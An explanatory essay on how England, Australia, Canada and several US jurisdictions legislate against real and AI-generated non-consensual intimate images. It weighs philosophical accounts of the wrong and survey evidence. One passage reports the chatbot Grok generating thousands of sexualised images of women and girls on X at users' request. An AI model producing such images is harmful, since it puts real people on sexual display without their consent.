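# Laws that treat real and AI-generated intimate images alike

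## What a rule that ignores an image's origin is

Non-consensual intimate imagery is pictures or films that show, or appear to show, a person nude, partly nude or in a sexual act, made or shared without that person's consent. In the 2010s legislators in several countries wrote specific offences against it. They mostly had in mind a former partner posting private photographs, hence the early name "revenge porn". Software can now produce the same kind of picture of someone who never undressed in front of a camera. Some laws apply in the same way whether a camera, an editing program or an AI generator produced the image. Others cover only real or only fabricated images, or cover both on different terms.

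The difference between real and AI-generated images can be hard to establish when it matters. In April 2022, less than three weeks before an election, a stranger wrote to ask Cara Hunter, a Northern Ireland Assembly member defending her seat, whether she was the woman in a pornographic video going round on WhatsApp. She told The Guardian in *‘It was extremely pornographic’* (2025) that she first wondered whether the woman looked like her, until a friend suggested that somebody might have put her face on another person's body. The police told her that nobody had committed a crime and that they lacked the technology and expertise to investigate. Two months later she searched for her name and found a forum where people were asking whether the video was real.

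Hunter eventually found the original film by running screenshots through reverse image search engines, and the woman in it was someone else. Published accounts still disagree about what kind of video had circulated. The Guardian describes a deepfake, a video in which AI has replaced one person's face with another's. The Irish Times' *Online abuse* (2022), written weeks after the election, describes a 44-second clip from a film on an American pornography site. The woman's face was obscured, and the clip came with Hunter's own photographs, including one in a bikini from her private social media account. On this account, nobody altered the film, but the caption falsely identified the woman as Hunter. The consequences for Hunter were the same either way: people shared the video thousands of times, and a man stopped her in the street and asked for oral sex.

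An image's origin, or provenance, is how it came to exist, whether a camera took it, someone edited it from a photograph, or software generated it. An authentic image is a photograph or film of something that happened in front of a camera. A synthetic image is one that software generated or whose content software altered. Brightening a nude photograph does not change what it shows, so the photograph is still authentic. An origin-neutral rule is a legal rule that applies regardless of an image's origin.

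An image can be authentic in this sense and still mislead. If The Irish Times' account is right, the Hunter clip was an authentic film of a stranger with a false name attached. An origin-neutral rule does not automatically cover such a clip. That depends on whether the law is written in terms of whom an image shows or whom it appears to show.

### Five respects in which a law can be neutral

Few laws ignore an image's origin entirely. A law can treat real and AI-generated images alike in some respects and differently in others, including what it covers, what a prosecutor must prove, how heavy the penalty is, which images a platform must remove, and who is liable.

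Coverage comes first, because the other four do not arise under a law that leaves out synthetic images. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, a survey of American statutes, describes a New York case. Between 2019 and 2021, more than a dozen women discovered fake explicit videos of themselves. A former classmate had taken pictures from their social media accounts, put their faces into pornographic films, and posted the results with their names, addresses and phone numbers. New York then had no statute against manipulated explicit images of adults. Prosecutors could charge him under the law on child sexual abuse material only because they identified one video of a victim who had been under age. New York's statute now covers such images. Canada's provincial laws were similarly uneven. Dunn (2024), in *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes*, counted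 only four provinces whose intimate-image laws extended to altered pictures.

A law may cover both kinds of image and still require more evidence for one of them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the US federal statute of 2025, covers authentic images and what it calls digital forgeries. For a forgery, as Mohlin explains, a reasonable person viewing the image must find it indistinguishable from an authentic depiction. A prosecutor with an authentic photograph doesn't have to prove this. The fault element, meaning what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded in order to be guilty, can also make origin matter in a less obvious way. If an offence required the sharer to know that the image was fake, anyone who forwarded the Hunter video believing it to be real would have committed no offence, even though that belief was what hurt her.

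If one offence covers both real and AI-generated images, the same maximum sentence applies to both, though a judge may still consider an image's origin within that limit. If the offences are separate, the maximums may differ.

For platforms with a duty to remove images, the main constraint is time. Diane Forsythe, a candidate for another party in the same Northern Ireland election, was also falsely linked to a pornographic video, which began circulating widely less than a week before polling day. If the duty covered only authentic images, or only synthetic ones, someone would have had to establish the video's origin within those few days. A duty that covers both removes that step, although the platform still has to decide whether the complaint is valid.

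Neutrality is hardest to achieve in assigning liability, because synthetic images involve people who have no counterpart in photography. These include the makers of nudification tools, which turn an ordinary picture of a person into a synthetic intimate image, and the people who type the requests. English law has a single offence for sharing authentic and synthetic intimate images, but it treats the making of them differently. The Guardian reports that in 2025 Parliament made it illegal to create a sexual deepfake or to ask someone else for one. An amendment in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* bore the heading "Creating purported sexual image of adult", and the word "purported" confines that offence to images that only seem to be photographs of the person. Secretly filming a real person undressing falls under the older offence of voyeurism.

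### Three drafting forms

Legislators have used three forms, and later parts of the law follow from which one they pick.

- A single offence covers authentic and synthetic images in the same words, as the English sharing offence does.
- Parallel offences sit side by side in one law, one for each kind of image, with similar elements and penalties; the TAKE IT DOWN Act takes this form.
- A synthetic-only offence applies only if the image is not an ordinary photograph, as with Florida's offence concerning an "altered sexual depiction".

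A synthetic-only offence is not neutral on its own. Pairing it with an older offence for photographs can bring the law close to neutrality, but one gap remains when a prosecutor cannot say which offence applies. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania faced a version of this problem. They accused a woman of harassment, saying that she had circulated deepfakes in which girls from her daughter's cheerleading circle appeared to drink, vape or pose naked. The Daily Dot's *Case against ‘deepfake mom’ falls apart after prosecutors backtrack* reported that they backed away from the claim that the material was manipulated at a preliminary hearing. A harassment charge does not in principle require the pictures to be fake, as a charge under a synthetic-only offence would.

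### England's three decisions

Origin-neutral law in England predates AI-generated intimate images. Parliament ignored an image's origin in 1994, made it matter in 2015, and ignored it again in 2023.

The *Protection of Children Act 1978* made it an offence to take or distribute indecent photographs of children. By the early 1990s, police and child-safety campaigners feared that the Act would not cover digital pictures, according to *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, a critical history of these offences. Section 84 of the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994* addressed this by adding "or pseudo-photograph" after "photograph" and "make" beside "take".

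A pseudo-photograph is an image that "appears to be a photograph", whether it was made by computer graphics or in some other way. The test therefore depends on how the finished picture looks, not on how it was made. Under the part of the 1994 Act headed *Obscenity and Pornography and Videos*, a pseudo-photograph also counts as showing a child if that is the impression it conveys, even where some of the physical features are an adult's. The drafters were thinking of a child's head spliced onto another body, or a picture of an adult airbrushed to look younger. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* notes that the same words probably cover deepfakes, because deepfakes look like photographs. Drawings and obvious renderings do not, and Parliament passed a separate offence for those in 2009.

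Because the new words went into the existing offence, photographs and pseudo-photographs carried the same maximum penalty, which was three years' imprisonment at the time and ten after a further Act in 2000. The new words also changed the law on real photographs, which few people had expected. Lawyers at first took "make" to refer to pseudo-photographs, since a camera "takes" a picture. Then, in *R v Bowden*, a man who had downloaded indecent photographs of children and printed some of them appealed against his conviction for making them. The Court of Appeal held that "make" applied to both kinds of image, and that a person who downloads a photograph makes one because doing so creates a new file. Downloading could then carry the heavier penalty for making, without the statutory defences open to someone charged only with possession.

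Twenty-one years later Parliament created the first English offence aimed at sharing adults' sexual pictures, in section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*. It punished anyone who disclosed a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of a person in it and with the intention of causing that person distress. The maximum was two years. Section 35 then took most synthetic images out again. It dealt with photographs that someone had altered, or had combined with another photograph or with anything else. Such an image did not count as private and sexual if any one of three conditions held:

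1. it contained no photographed or filmed image that was itself private and sexual;
2. it was private or sexual only because of the alteration or combination;
3. the person in question appeared with the sexual content only because of the alteration or combination.

The conditions overlapped, but each had a purpose. The second excluded a holiday snapshot that software had turned into a nude. The third was needed to exclude a face pasted onto a pornographic performer's body, because the underlying film really was private and sexual but showed somebody else. The offence still covered an authentic intimate picture that someone had merely retouched. The Ministry of Justice explained in the UK Government's *Factsheet* of October 2014 that the offence would apply to manipulated material that originated in a photograph, but not where the manipulation alone made it sexual.

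Even if the Hunter video had circulated in England and Wales, where the offence applied, this law would not have covered it. If someone had swapped the faces, the third condition would have excluded it. If the film was unaltered, the woman in it was a stranger, and the person the sender meant to distress did not appear in it.

The government's factsheet states the exclusion without giving a reason, but a likely one appears in the House of Lords debate. Lord Marks of Henley-on-Thames, a Liberal Democrat peer who had pressed for a new offence, described the wrong as "a gross breach of trust", in the speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill Debate* (2014). He said that partners take the pictures in the privacy of a relationship and one of them then displays them to the world. A fabricated picture involves no such breach, because there was never a private picture.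 This reason is inferred from one supporter's description of the harm, and no minister is on record as giving it. Lord Marks's own draft clause, which he withdrew in favour of the government's, referred to a "private sexual image" and contained no exception for altered images.

The 2015 Act's drafters anticipated synthetic images and deliberately excluded them. The official notes to the Act mention altering part of a picture with a computer program, splicing two photographs together, and placing people on a wholly computer-generated background.

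The exclusion lasted eight years. During that time, a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" popularised face-swapped pornography of celebrities in 2017, and the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended a new set of offences in 2022. The government adopted the Commission's tiered scheme in the Online Safety Act 2023. Royal Holloway's *New protections for private and intimate images and videos* describes a basic offence of sharing without consent and three more serious ones, for sharing to humiliate, sharing for sexual gratification and threatening to share. The Act reversed the exclusion through its definitions. An amendment by the minister Lord Parkinson, printed in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, added the words "or altered" after "made". His explanatory note says that "photograph" and "film" then include an altered image that appears to be a photograph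 or film. This is essentially the 1994 test from the law on children, now applied to adults.

The comparison is open to the objection that the two bodies of law protect different things. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* distinguishes the child-protection offences, which treat the material as wrong in itself, from the offences concerning adults, which generally rest on a lack of consent or a denial of dignity. On that view, Parliament could reasonably have ignored origin for children and considered it for adults. But whether this justifies the 2015 line depends on what the wrong to adults is. If it is betraying a confidence, a fake falls outside it. If it is putting someone on sexual display without their consent, it matters little whether a camera was used, and by 2023 Parliament had moved much nearer the second view.

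## Deciding whether a fake image does the same wrong as a real one

Whether Parliament drew a reasonable line in 2015 depends on what sharing an intimate image does to the person in it. Lawyers and philosophers have given four main answers: it exposes something private, it spreads a falsehood, it violates the person's sexual autonomy and dignity, or it overrides their authority over their own image. A picture that everybody knows is fake is a better test of these answers than one that viewers take for a photograph, which often does several of these things at once.

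Many sexualised images are clearly fake to the people who see them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that in December 2025, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls directly in the site's comment threads. Someone who reads the request above such an image knows that the person shown never posed for it.

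### Four accounts of the wrong

The privacy account is closest to the breach of trust that Lord Marks described in 2014. Someone undresses for one viewer, or for none, and another person widens the audience without asking. This account fits leaked photographs and hidden cameras well, but it fits fakes badly because a fake reveals no private fact. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) considers the privacy wrongs that the American scholar William Prosser listed in 1960. Making a fake from pictures that a woman posted herself does not intrude on her seclusion. It publishes no embarrassing fact about her, since the scene never happened. Putting someone in a false light requires a misled audience, and readers of a Grok thread are not misled. The remaining wrong is appropriating a person's likeness for one's own advantage, and Kirkpatrick doubts that people who make fakes to intimidate,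 harass or amuse gain the relevant kind of advantage.

A defender of the privacy account could reply that privacy includes control over who sees one's body, and that a convincing nudified picture takes that control from the woman pictured even though software invented the anatomy. This reply is somewhat persuasive when viewers think they are seeing her actual body. When they know they are not, her remaining complaint is that strangers are looking at her as if she had undressed for them, which concerns sexual autonomy rather than privacy.

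On the false-statement account, the wrong is making people believe something untrue and damaging. The account therefore doesn't cover authentic images unless someone attaches a false name to them. It explains Cara Hunter's case better than rival accounts do, because if The Irish Times is right that the film was unaltered, the wrong was a lie about who the woman was. But on this account the Grok pictures are not wrongful, because nobody believes them, and a prominent "fake" caption would excuse almost any image.

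A fake image may damage a person's reputation even among viewers who don't believe it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment with fabricated videos of the politicians Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma. Viewers correctly suspected that the videos were fake but still thought less of both politicians, and the drop was largest among people who had supported them. The videos showed politicians saying extreme things, so the result may not apply to sexual images. If it does, an openly fake nude can damage a woman's reputation among people it never deceived, and the false-statement account cannot explain that harm.

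The third account rests on sexual autonomy, which Allen (2022), in *Deepfake Porn and the Law Commission's Final Report on Intimate Image Abuse*, describes as a person's right to choose "who sees them as a sexual being". A further objection, based on dignity, is that using someone as sexual material for other people degrades them. Both objections apply to the woman in the Grok thread because somebody put her on sexual display in front of strangers, even though the picture was AI-generated and the viewers didn't believe it was real.

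The autonomy argument is hard to limit. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman asked why people should condemn a deepfake that its maker keeps secret for ever when most do not condemn private sexual fantasies, a problem he called the pervert's dilemma. His answer was that such fakes belong to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains why many of them are so serious, but objects that a rich, straight, white Western man would also have a complaint if someone made one of him. A legislator who relies on autonomy still has to explain why the law should cover a realistic picture but not a daydream or a dirty story about a neighbour.

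Kirkpatrick's own account, the fourth, starts from wrongs that do no harm. A trespasser who crosses someone's garden while the owner is away, and damages nothing, has still wronged the owner. The philosopher David Owens explains such cases by people's interest in having the power to permit or forbid certain acts, whether or not those acts bring any benefit or damage. Kirkpatrick extends this to faces and voices. People act in public through their appearance, so they have an interest in being the only source of the actions others see them perform. Software that turns a woman's photographs into a sexual performance uses her own features to make her appear to do something she did not choose to do.

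Kirkpatrick's argument rests on two invented cases. The first is Öhman's secret deepfake, made with technology that guarantees neither the subject nor any third person will ever learn of it. No harm can follow, but Kirkpatrick thinks most people will still say that the maker did something wrong. In the second, a forger restages a pornographic actor's published scene with a body double, frame by frame, and then adds the actor's face. The result reveals nothing new and misstates nothing, because the actor did perform that scene and agreed to its release. Accounts based on controlling information imply that the forger did nothing wrong. Kirkpatrick disagrees, and compares the forger to a creditor who steals a debtor's chequebook and writes himself a cheque for exactly the £50 owed, a payment the debtor never authorised.

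The comparison with a forged cheque also covers images that are openly fake. A forged signature is still a forgery when the bank spots it, so on this view a watermark or disclaimer may prevent deception without removing the wrong. The comparison also covers authentic images, because someone who sends a nude photograph to a partner has authorised only that partner to see it, and a partner who posts it online claims an authority the sender never gave.

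Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will see a secret fake as fantasy with better tools and feel that it does no wrong. Kirkpatrick calls this "a genuine intuition stalemate". The disagreement matters a good deal for laws against making images but much less for laws against sharing them.

A second weakness concerns pictures made by hand. Kirkpatrick does not want to condemn portraits, caricatures or the customer who shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph. The theory therefore distinguishes depiction, which relies on an artist's own skill, from simulation, in which an algorithm processes someone's biometric data. But a patient person with an ordinary editing program can produce much the same nude as a nudification tool, and under the narrow version of the theory it is unclear whether that person has done the same wrong. Applying a law that copied the distinction would require finding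 out which tool the maker used, which is a question about the image's origin. The English test is whether the image appears to be a photograph, so it avoids that question. Kirkpatrick's broader principle, that people should have authority over who does what with their image, supports the English test well enough.

### The Law Commission's answer in 2022

The Law Commission combined several accounts of the wrong in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the summary of its final report, which says that taking or sharing intimate images without consent violates "the sexual autonomy, bodily privacy and dignity of the person depicted". The Commission recommended that sharing such an image should be an offence whether the image is "an original, altered or created in any way". The image only has to appear to be an intimate image of the victim, and the Commission named deepfakes and nudified pictures as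 examples.

The Commission was responding partly to gaps in the law, such as the 2015 Act's exclusion of altered images. It wanted one definition of "intimate" for every offence, based on what an image shows, regardless of what the person was wearing or doing at the time. It chose this basis partly to cover pictures taken up skirts and down blouses, where the victim is fully dressed. A nudified holiday photo qualifies in much the same way, because it shows the victim nude although she was not.

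The case for punishing threats also supports covering fake images. The Commission wanted to punish people who threaten to share an image that does not exist, since the victim is frightened whether or not the image is real. It would be odd if a man could go to prison for threatening to post an invented picture but not for generating one and posting it.

Relying on what the image shows also gave the Commission a limit that autonomy alone does not provide. The Commission excluded pictures of semen on an ordinary photograph of someone because they do not depict the victim intimately, though it called them violating. It also excluded zoomed-in pictures of clothed people in the street.

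The Commission treated real and fake images less alike when it came to creating them. It recommended an offence of taking an intimate image without consent but no offence of making one, because most of the harm from a made image arises when somebody shares it or threatens to. According to Allen, the Commission accepted that making a deepfake violates its subject's sexual autonomy, but thought that a victim who never learns of it suffers little or no harm. It considered secret filming a more tangible violation of privacy, and one that violates autonomy whether or not the victim knows. Its terms of reference, printed in *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, also required it to respect the maker's freedom of expression. After weighing this, it concluded that a making offence would be disproportionate.

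Allen finds this inconsistent with another of the Commission's recommendations, that prosecutors should not have to prove harm. McGlynn and Rackley (2021) had supported that recommendation at the consultation stage, in *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse*. Allen argues that if sharing a picture is wrong in itself, so is making one.

The objection goes a little too far. Speed limits exist because speeding tends to hurt people, even though a driver can break one without hurting anyone. A legislator can likewise ban conduct because it usually does harm, without requiring prosecutors to prove harm each time. The Commission's position has a narrower problem. It treated a violation of autonomy that the victim never discovers as enough to punish secret filming but not enough to punish secretly making a fake, and it based the difference mostly on privacy. In effect,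 it used autonomy to include fakes in the sharing offence and privacy to exclude them from the law on producing images. Parliament abandoned the second part of this position in 2025, when it made creating sexual deepfakes a crime.

### The argument for a separate law

The best argument for a separate law on fakes draws on the Commission's exceptions for real photographs, two of which depend on an image's history. A streaker at a football match cannot complain when someone shares a photograph of the event, because the streaker had no reasonable expectation of privacy when it was taken. A person should not commit an offence by passing on a picture that its subject had already agreed to publish. Neither exception makes sense for a picture that no camera took. Fakes raise questions that photographs don't, such as whether the picture is satire, how closely it must resemble its subject, and whether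 anyone could mistake it for a photograph. With two offences, a legislature could write tests suited to each kind of image. The conviction would also show whether the offender exposed a secret or fabricated a scene.

People who take this view can add that a woman shown in a fake can truthfully say it isn't her, but no denial can restore what a woman loses when a real photograph of her is leaked. They don't have to favour a lighter penalty for fakes, because separate offences can carry the same maximum penalty. The argument has a further attraction in the United States because courts there have upheld intimate-image laws largely on privacy grounds.

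A separate law would have more drawbacks than this suggests, though. A single offence can include the exceptions for streakers and published pictures, since they never come up in a case about a fake. Denying that a picture is real helps only with people who believe the denial, and Hunter found that many did not. If a woman publicly says that one picture is fake, people may also wonder whether the next one is real.

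The argument for treating real and AI-generated images differently is strongest for making them, because filming someone with a hidden camera and typing a request into a program are plainly different acts. It is much weaker for sharing them, because the offender does the same thing in both cases, often without knowing whether the image is real.

### What the public thinks

The four accounts lead to different predictions about how people will react to a labelled fake. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) reports three early studies of American attitudes that tested this. In the main study, a representative sample of US adults judged pornographic deepfakes extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for their creators. Participants thought the videos were no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

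By contrast, participants thought non-sexual deepfakes were substantially less wrong when they were labeled, or when they did not show something defamatory such as illegal drug use. So people judged non-sexual deepfakes roughly as the false-statement account would suggest, but used some other standard for sexual ones. This counts against the view that an intimate fake does wrong only by deceiving, at least as a description of what Americans believed in 2021.

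In a follow-up study, people rated pornographic deepfakes as harmful as "revenge pornography" and slightly more blameworthy. The extra blame may reflect an extra act, because the deepfake case involved both creating and distributing the video, while the other case involved only distribution. Kugler and Pace conclude that American constitutional law should treat bans on sexual deepfakes like bans on sharing authentic images, and should not leave sexual deepfakes to defamation law.

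A much larger survey two years later found a gap in the other direction. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Australia, Mexico, Poland, South Korea and the United States, in May and June 2023. The polling firm YouGov drew samples meant to match each country's population by age, gender and region. Respondents scored a list of acts from −2 (should certainly stay legal) to 2 (should certainly be criminal). Every act scored above zero on average, even watching a deepfake.

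Respondents also rated acts with authentic images as somewhat more deserving of punishment. Sharing an authentic image scored 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person, a small effect by the usual conventions. Secretly filming someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of them. With this many respondents, almost any gap is statistically significant, even the 0.03 points between paying someone for a deepfake of a celebrity and paying for one of an ordinary person. The size of the gaps therefore matters more than their significance.

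People in these ten countries thus distinguished mainly between taking a real image and making a fake one, as the Law Commission did. They saw only a slight difference between sharing real images and sharing fake ones. Each respondent saw real and synthetic acts in the same list, which may have encouraged them to rank one above the other. The question was also about criminal law, whereas Kugler and Pace asked about harm and blame in their follow-up, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

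Neither result is much evidence about openly fake pictures in 2026. When Umbach and colleagues did their fieldwork, only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography. The others were reacting mainly to the questionnaire's description of "realistic-looking fake porn" that can be hard to recognise, so they were judging convincing fakes. Respondents in every country did strongly reject the suggestion that people shouldn't get upset when someone makes such a video of them, with average agreement between 1.4 and 1.8 on a seven-point scale.

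Later studies mostly examine fakes without comparing them with real photographs. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) summarises a 2024 US survey that found strong opposition to both making and sharing AI-generated intimate images, especially those showing sexual acts. Attitudes varied with the respondent's gender and with who had made the image. In a pre-registered experiment, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed digitally generated nudes to 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, varying the victim's race and gender to test the effect on judgments of blame and harm. An experiment that varied the origin of the same picture, real or AI-generated, would come closer to settling the comparison than either of the older surveys does.

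Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that 84% of Americans want protection against unauthorised use of a person's voice and likeness. This is only weak support for the authority account, because the question is so general that someone worried about fraud or faked political speeches would also agree.

Legislators can use attitude surveys to learn whether an offence would match what most people already think is wrong, and an experiment with labels can show which features of an image people object to. These methods cannot measure what a victim goes through, because the respondents are imagining it. They also cannot show which philosophical account is correct. If Kirkpatrick is right, someone who makes a secret fake has wronged its subject even if most survey respondents don't mind.

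### What victims report

Victims' own reports are more direct evidence of harm. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, used the same ten-country survey to study the 3,189 respondents who said someone had taken, made, stolen or shared an intimate image of them without consent, or threatened to share one. Of all respondents, 8.0% said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or sexual, while 14.2% reported being secretly photographed or filmed. The 8.0% covers any alteration, including editing by hand. Only 1.2% said someone had made a deepfake video of them.

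Of the victims, 61.4% reported at least one harm, and 33.4% said the experience had damaged their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report this. These figures describe each victim's most significant experience. Umbach and colleagues pool all kinds of abuse, so the figures do not show whether a synthetic image hurt less than an authentic one. Victims also reported which acts the experience had involved, so the same data might allow the comparison.

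In written answers, some victims said they had suffered no real effect because nobody had distributed the pictures. One was a Dutch woman whose abuser had kept the footage to himself, and who did not think it a problem that he still had it. These answers support the Law Commission's claim that most of the harm comes with sharing. But "footage" suggests a camera, and if she was filmed, the claim holds for some authentic images too. The Commission would then have to justify its distinction between secret filming and secret making by something other than how much victims suffer.

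A survey like this also misses everyone who does not know that an image of them exists. Umbach and colleagues give this as one reason their totals may be too low. Their figures therefore do not cover the case on which Allen and the Commission disagreed, a fake that its subject never discovers.

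## Wording an offence that covers real and generated images

An offence that covers fakes must be worded to fit images of events that never happened. Older offences often failed to cover fakes because they relied on the victim's expectation of privacy. Australia's federal Criminal Code used to cover "private sexual material", and an image counted as this only if the circumstances gave the person shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. Griffiths (2024), in *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament, reports that federal prosecutors thought the offence probably did not cover deepfakes. They reasoned that a victim takes no part in creating a fake and so has no expectation of privacy in it.

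Some lawmakers have since removed privacy from the definition of the offence and deal with it through exceptions. Others kept privacy in the definition for photographs and wrote a different test for fakes.

### One offence for every image

Australia removed it in September 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* replaced the old offence with section 474.17A of the Code, under which a prosecutor has to prove that:

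1. the accused used a "carriage service", in practice the phone network or the internet, to transmit material of another person;
2. that person is, or appears to be, 18 or older;
3. the material depicts, or appears to depict, the person in a sexual pose or activity, the person's sexual organs or anal region, or a woman's breasts;
4. the accused knew that the person did not consent to the transmission, or was reckless about it.

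The maximum sentence is six years' imprisonment. Subsection (2) makes it "irrelevant" whether the material is unaltered or was created or altered using technology, so the offence covers ordinary leaked photographs too, despite the Act's title. Someone who gives no thought to consent counts as reckless. Griffiths points out that the absence of consent is not itself an element, so a person who forwards a picture without thinking about consent can meet all four conditions even if the woman in it would have agreed. That person would have to rely on an exception.

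The main exception applies if a reasonable person would consider the transmission acceptable. The court looks at the material, the circumstances, the vulnerability of the person shown, the relationship between the two people, and how far the transmission affects the person's privacy. The government's explanatory memorandum gives as examples commercially published material, photographs for which models posed with permission, and images that are "solely satirical in nature". The accused has to point to some evidence that an exception applies, and the prosecution then has to disprove it. The test is flexible enough to deal with any kind of image, but someone deciding whether to post a crude satirical fake of a politician can't tell from the statute whether the exception would apply.

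The maximum rises by one year, to seven, if the person who transmitted the material was also "responsible for the creation or alteration of the material". The phrase is not limited to AI. On its ordinary meaning, it applies to a man who photographed his partner naked and later posted the picture, because he created the photograph. The maximum also rises for someone who already has three or more civil penalties for similar conduct.

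Section 474.17A doesn't cover threats, but Griffiths notes that prosecutors may be able to use the general offence of menacing, harassing or offensive use of a carriage service. Posting or threatening to post an intimate image without consent also carries a civil penalty, A$156,500 when Griffiths wrote, whether or not the image has been altered.

In England, section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence to intentionally share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state, without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. Two further definitions in the Act are needed to cover fakes. Parliament redefined "photograph" in 2023 to include an image that only appears to be one. Without that change, a court might have held that a generated picture was not a photograph. The Act also defines "intimate state" by what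 the picture shows or appears to show, not by what the person was doing.

Only magistrates can try the basic offence, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison. It rises to two years if the sharer intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for somebody's sexual gratification. Two years is a third of the Australian maximum for similar conduct. Motive matters far more to the sentence in England, because Australian law has no separate tier for it, though a judge can take it into account.

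Threats also carry up to two years in prison in England. The offender must either intend to make the victim, or someone who knows the victim, fear that he will carry out the threat, or be reckless about causing that fear. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the photograph exists or, if it does, that it is intimate. A man who threatens a woman over "those pictures" therefore commits the offence whether he has real ones, plans to generate some, or is bluffing.

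Canada also has a single offence, but it defines real and synthetic images separately. Section 162.1 of the *Criminal Code* (1985), as it stood in October 2026, punishes anyone who publishes or distributes an intimate image knowing that the person shown did not consent, or being reckless about it. The maximum sentence is ten years, including for threats to publish. For a recording, the prosecution must show that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy both when the recording was made and when the accused shared it. A synthetic image, including one made by AI software, must instead show an identifiable person and be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person", and no expectation of privacy is required.

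The Canadian form applies the same penalty to both kinds of image, and the same defence for conduct that serves the public good. Prosecutors still need a theory of where the image came from, because evidence that satisfies one definition does little to satisfy the other. The maximum sentence becomes 14 years if the accused knew or ought to have known that the image was made during or just after an aggravated sexual assault on the person shown, though this provision can hardly ever apply to a fake.

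The Colorado General Assembly's *Preventing Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Digital Depictions Act* (2025) rewrote the state's offence to name both a "private intimate image" and an "intimate digital depiction". The prosecutor must prove that disclosing the image, or threatening to disclose it, caused physical, emotional or reputational harm. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused either intended to harass, intimidate or coerce the person shown, or knew or should have known that the person reasonably expected the image to stay private.

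Applying the privacy alternative to a fake raises the difficulty that Australian prosecutors described. A man who sells a fake nude of a colleague without ill will towards them could argue that nobody expects a picture they have never heard of to stay private. A court might answer that people expect others not to publish any nude picture of them, real or fake, but the legislature could have avoided the argument by writing only "without consent" for both kinds of image.

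New York added fakes to its adult offence in 2023. Section 245.15 of the Penal Law, as quoted in a later New York State Senate bill, covers intimate images "created or altered by digitization". The offender must intend to harm the other person's emotional, financial or physical welfare, and must know or have reason to know that the person did not consent. Digitization means to "alter an image in a realistic manner" using pictures of somebody else or computer-generated images, which is a little too narrow for an offence that also covers "created" images. The definition fits a face swap or a nudified photograph, but fits less well when a generator produces a likeness from a text prompt without altering a particular image.

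New York did not extend the same definition to its offences on child sexual abuse material until July 2025. The New York Criminal Lawyer Blog's *Applying NY's Revenge Porn "Digitization" Language to CSAM Crimes* reports that an appeals court has since held that one of those offences did not cover morphed pictures before the change. The ruling does not concern adults, but it suggests that a New York court would probably also have excluded morphed pictures from an adult offence that mentioned only photographs.

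### Two offences in one law

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) creates separate offences for real and AI-generated intimate images but uses mostly the same wording for both. Each requires that someone knowingly use an online service to publish an intimate picture of an identifiable adult. The person depicted must not have voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and it must not be a matter of public concern. The publisher must also either intend harm or cause it.

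The offences differ in one element. For an authentic image, the prosecutor must prove that someone obtained or created it in circumstances where the accused knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted expected privacy. For a digital forgery, the prosecutor must instead prove that the person depicted did not consent to publication. Congress thus treated the wrong as a breach of privacy for authentic images and as something closer to a violation of autonomy for forgeries.

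The Act is unclear about whether consent to publication matters when the image is authentic. The offence does not list lack of consent as an element, but the Act has a rule that agreeing to the creation of a picture does not amount to agreeing to its publication, which would be pointless if consent to publication were irrelevant. The Act also does not make clear whether "knowingly" applies only to publishing or also to the fact that the image is a forgery. If it applies to both, the forgery offence does not cover people who forward a convincing fake believing it to be real.

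The Act borrows its definition of an intimate picture from *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a section of the US Code that Congress passed in 2022. That definition includes uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus, the nipple of a woman or an adolescent girl, and certain images of sexual fluids. English law also covers pictures of someone in underwear or on the toilet, unless they show the kind of thing people ordinarily see in public. A realistic fake of a colleague in her underwear at home could therefore be an offence in England but not under the federal Act.

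The borrowed definition also contains a drafting error. Sexually explicit conduct should be its own category, but it appears as the third item in the list of ways sexual fluids may be displayed, which makes no sense if read literally. A court would probably correct the error, but defence lawyers could argue that the definition excludes a picture of a sexual act in which bedclothes cover everything else it lists.

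Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison under either offence, or up to three years if the person shown is a minor. Threatening to publish an authentic image of an adult also carries up to two years, but threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months. For threats involving images of minors, the maximums are three years and 30 months. The Act contains no explanation for the lower penalties for threats to publish forgeries.

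The six-month difference between the maximum sentences is awkward because the victim of a threat often hasn't seen any picture. Suppose a man who has no nude pictures of a former colleague tells her that he will post some. Under English law, a prosecutor needs no further facts. An American prosecutor has to decide whether the man was threatening to commit the offence for real images or the one for generated images, even though no image exists.

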